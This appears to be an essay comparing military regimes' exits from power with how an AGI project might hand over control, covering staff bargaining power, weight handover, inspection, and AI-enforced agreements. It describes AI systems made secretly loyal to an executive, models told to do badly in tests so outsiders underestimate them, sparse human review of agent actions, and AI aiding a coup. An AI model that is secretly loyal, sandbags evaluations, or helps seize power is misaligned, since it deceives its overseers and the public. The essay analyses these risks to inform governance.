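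The comparison also fails on secret loyalty. An executive could order his AI staff to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to the ones they designed, some of which might end up in the armed forces. South Korea's Hanahoe also cut across the official chain of command, but rivals knew who its members were and wanted their jobs. Secretly loyal AI systems might have no such rivals.

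The third is exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Many employees can now use a new model before the public does. That group may shrink as models become more dangerous and as AI takes over the research, until only a few executives or officials are left. They could tell a model to do badly in tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

AI might refuse illegal orders more reliably than soldiers do, because a developer could train every copy of a system to reject them. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends this, and adds that no single person should command enough military AI to seize power. But illegal orders can be hard to identify, because in a constitutional crisis two authorities often both claim to be acting legally. The paper also acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, although those that depend on contracts or other institutions would be harder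 to change.

### What staff could still refuse in 2026

All three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than today's, and AI companies still need people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tried to estimate how much, using a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had reached AL4 on 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

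METR, an independent nonprofit that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR concluded human researchers were still in control, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be far from accurate. Even if it is roughly right, its effect on employees' bargaining power is unclear. Each researcher who resigned would take away more output, but the company would also need fewer researchers, which would make it easier to find enough loyal ones.

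People also check only a little of what the AI workers do. In August, Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at any one time on its main internal platform. Software screened every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system picked out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a human.

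Researchers have the most influence when rival companies want to hire them. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had used their power to override the board that was supposed to supervise him.

Recruitment can also push companies towards caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that when a responsible practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in.

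If enough soldiers refuse an order, nobody carries it out, but an AI project continues when one researcher resigns. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that within days Amodei, Altman and others were calling for slower development. The timing doesn't prove that Coxon changed their minds, and his resignation didn't directly stop anything.

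### Would a project split?

Geddes argues that officers go back to barracks together because they care more about the army's unity than about holding office. AI companies have factions too, for example over how long to test a model before releasing it. But the losing side can leave at little risk, while a minority of officers who act alone may face prison or execution. When Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, OpenAI carried on and the industry gained another competitor. A split like that gives a company's leaders a reason to treat dissenters better, or to move faster, but little reason to hand over control.

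The comparison works better for a single government project, because secrecy rules and the absence of rival employers would keep unhappy staff from leaving, and their quarrels could do more damage inside the project. Leaders might then prefer to pass the most divisive decisions to another body.

Automation would weaken even this motive, because a project run by a few people with an obedient AI workforce would have few factions left. It would look more like a strongman's regime than a military one, and strongmen seldom negotiate their way out of power. Fearon and Francois list seven transitions under constitutions written by the old regime and seven without one. Five of the second group followed personalist regimes, and none of the first did. The two chose these cases as examples, but they also say that more institutionalised autocracies are much more likely to attempt a transition under a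 constitution they have written.

### A profession to return to

Huntington thought that soldiers could give up government fairly easily because they had another profession to resume. An AGI project would have no separate profession to return to, because its work is building the AI it would hand over. Some proposals would also keep everyone else out of that work. Forethought's draft treaty, for instance, would ban large training runs that the international project had not approved.

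Google could hand over control of its most advanced AI and still have a huge advertising business, but OpenAI and Anthropic do little except build and sell AI. Most of their staff could work for the new authority, and it could pay off the rest, as Serra did when he let surplus Spanish officers leave on an active officer's pay. Executives and shareholders would bear most of the loss, and they would also have to agree to the handover.

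Soldiers who hand over power can also retake it, because they keep their weapons and chain of command. An AGI project that gave up everything would be less dangerous to its successor, but it would also have no way to make the successor keep its promises.

### Handing over the weights and the computers

In Fearon and Francois's model, a bargain lasts only if the departing rulers keep some strength to defend it. A project that handed over every copy of its model weights and all its computers would have no such strength left.

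Suppose a project replaces the army in the model's example, where staying in power is worth 4.74 and the whole future is worth 10. After leaving power, the project would have no strength left to punish a broken promise, so the new authority would give it nothing. The project would therefore refuse to leave as long as it had any chance of staying in power.

If the project kept copies of everything, it could try to retake control at any time. It would win a fight with probability 0.9, the same as its chance of surviving a year in power. The new authority would therefore expect 0.9 × 2.37 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.13 from a fight and would accept any deal worth at least that much, so the project could keep the other 6.87.

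| What the project keeps | Most that leaving could be worth | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but a promise | 0 | Stays |
| Copies that never go out of date | 6.87 | Leaves, with about 69% of the income for good |
| Copies that stay useful for two years on average | 1.82 | Stays |

The last row matters because weights go out of date. If the copies had a 50% chance each year of becoming useless, even all of the income for as long as they lasted would be worth only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 1.82 years' income. Old copies give less protection the faster AI improves, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

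The handover could also be more dangerous if the project expected its copies of the model to become outdated. A former AGI project might strike before it lost its strength, as Myanmar's army did after the 2020 election. An announcement that the new authority was about to finish training a better model might prompt it to act.

An AGI project also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of its model's weights, whereas a civilian government can count an army's tanks and bases. The new authority might therefore fear that the project would retake power, even if the project had handed over everything. Large data centres are much harder to hide than weights, and a model is of limited use without them, so controlling the computers could make the authority more secure than collecting the weights.

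The prediction that a project would refuse to hand over its system assumes that its leaders care only about income and influence. Executives who believe their system could cause a catastrophe gain something from handing it over that a successor cannot take away. Officers who valued the army's unity were in a similar position, and some gave up power without any guarantee.

### Shared keys and inspectors

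Forethought's proposal to encrypt the weights and divide access among several governments suggests a middle course. If the project kept one piece of the key and nobody could decrypt the weights without it, the project could stop the new authority from using the model but could not use it alone. This veto would be less threatening than a copy of the weights, and the new authority could not set it aside as it could a written veto.

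A veto of this kind has limits. The authority could copy the weights while the model was running, or train a replacement model, and either would make the old key useless. If two holders fell out, they could also leave a useful system locked. A project with this veto would have much less than the copies in the table provide, so it might still need other reasons to leave.

Inspection requires less of both sides, because the project keeps its system and lets outsiders examine it. METR's study of Anthropic is a small example, since the company invited METR and limited what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

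The inspectors could still contradict the company. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company reported that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

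Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That objection would be stronger if the inspectors worked for a rival government.

A thorough inspection would need more access than most companies give outsiders. To find secret loyalties, *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that auditors see the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and a record of every change to it. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Such inspectors could make a bargain easier to reach by establishing how strong the project is, which Fearon and Francois's model assumes both sides already know.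 But inspectors can only give warnings, so someone else must be able to act on them.

### Outsiders strong enough to matter

Reagan's letter mattered in Seoul because South Korea relied on American troops and wanted the Olympics to go ahead. An AGI project with a long lead might need very little from anyone. According to *AI-Enabled Coups*, a leading project could extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies instead of workers would also depend less on its citizens, as happens in some oil states. Strikes would put much less pressure on a government if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

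In 2026, AI companies still depend on outsiders for chips, electricity, customers and capital. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings. This dependence gives outsiders leverage now, but they may have less after a project pulls ahead. Foreign donors, by contrast, could keep pressing coup leaders for years.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. If a project can improve its models by finding better methods, the threat to cut off its chips could be weaker. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a cut-off would still reduce how much research they could do.

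Outsiders also have to be willing to use their leverage. The American government could do more than anyone else to restrain American companies, but when Amodei called for regulation in September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

### Handing over to whom?

After a coup, it is usually clear that the officers should hand power to civilians chosen by election. An AGI project, by contrast, may start lawfully, as a private company or as a programme that an elected government has set up. If a company hands its system to the government, doing so may give one person more power than the company had.

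*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a head of state centralises AI development on security grounds and keeps the best systems for himself. The systems help his party win landslide elections and help him monitor the public and prosecute opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and uses the emergency to dissolve the legislature. He would not have to overthrow an elected government, because he would already lead it. Yoon Suk Yeol was also a lawfully elected president when he sent troops to the National Assembly in 2024, and reluctant soldiers helped stop him.

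The paper therefore advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If they build one anyway, it recommends spreading control among several people and institutions and giving the legislature the means to oversee it. A handover on these terms would divide power among bodies that could check one another.

A lawful start also helps, because the people running the project would have committed no coup and might need no amnesty. A legislature could write an end date into the law that created the project, before anyone inside had much power to defend. Imposing an end later is hard. Brazil's Institutional Act 5 lasted ten years and ended only because President Geisel chose to give up its powers.

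### If AI could enforce the promises

AI might also remove the commitment problem that has made it hard for many military regimes to give up power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), suggest that groups with different values could agree on a compromise, design AI systems to pursue it, and give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it.

"AGI and Lock-In" describes how an institution run by AI systems might stay faithful to its original terms. The designers would store copies of the AI systems in many places and use error-correcting codes, which detect and repair damaged data. When a new case arose, the institution could start fresh copies that had never had a chance to change their goals, inform each one differently, and let them discuss the answer.

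In the worked example, the two sides divide a total of 10. Staying in power is worth 4.74 to the project, and the chance of taking over through a revolution is worth 2.63 to everyone else. If an AI system could enforce any division, both sides would gain from one that gave the project between 4.74 and 7.37. The project would not need to keep any weights or computers, because its protection would no longer depend on its own strength.

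Both sides would have to trust the AI enforcing the handover agreement, and nobody can yet guarantee that a very capable AI system will pursue the goals its designers intended. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this, and are more confident that AI could preserve the agreement's terms than that it would carry them out. The project giving up control would probably also have the best AI, so it would be best placed to build an enforcer that was secretly loyal to it. The new authority would need independent experts and comparable AI systems to detect such loyalty.

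An effective enforcer would create another danger, because unjust terms could last as long as fair ones. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI-based institutions could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if they faced no stronger opponent, though they don't claim this is likely.

The armies' guarantees against prosecution eventually ended or weakened. Turkey's immunity clause lasted 28 years and Argentina's Due Obedience law 18. Chilean courts narrowed the 1978 amnesty after a reform had retired older judges. AI systems need not age or retire, and if one had enforced that amnesty as the junta intended, Miguel Krassnoff would never have gone to prison for the crimes he committed in Pinochet's secret police in the 1970s.

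The parties could design an enforcer to allow change by certain routes. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting. They also point out that an institution need not be permanent from the start. Its controllers could make it secure for a few decades and extend that later, so a temporary arrangement could become permanent without any single decision to make it so. An enforcer could enforce an expiry date as reliably as any other term, but the parties would have to agree on the date before they gave the enforcer power over the rest.
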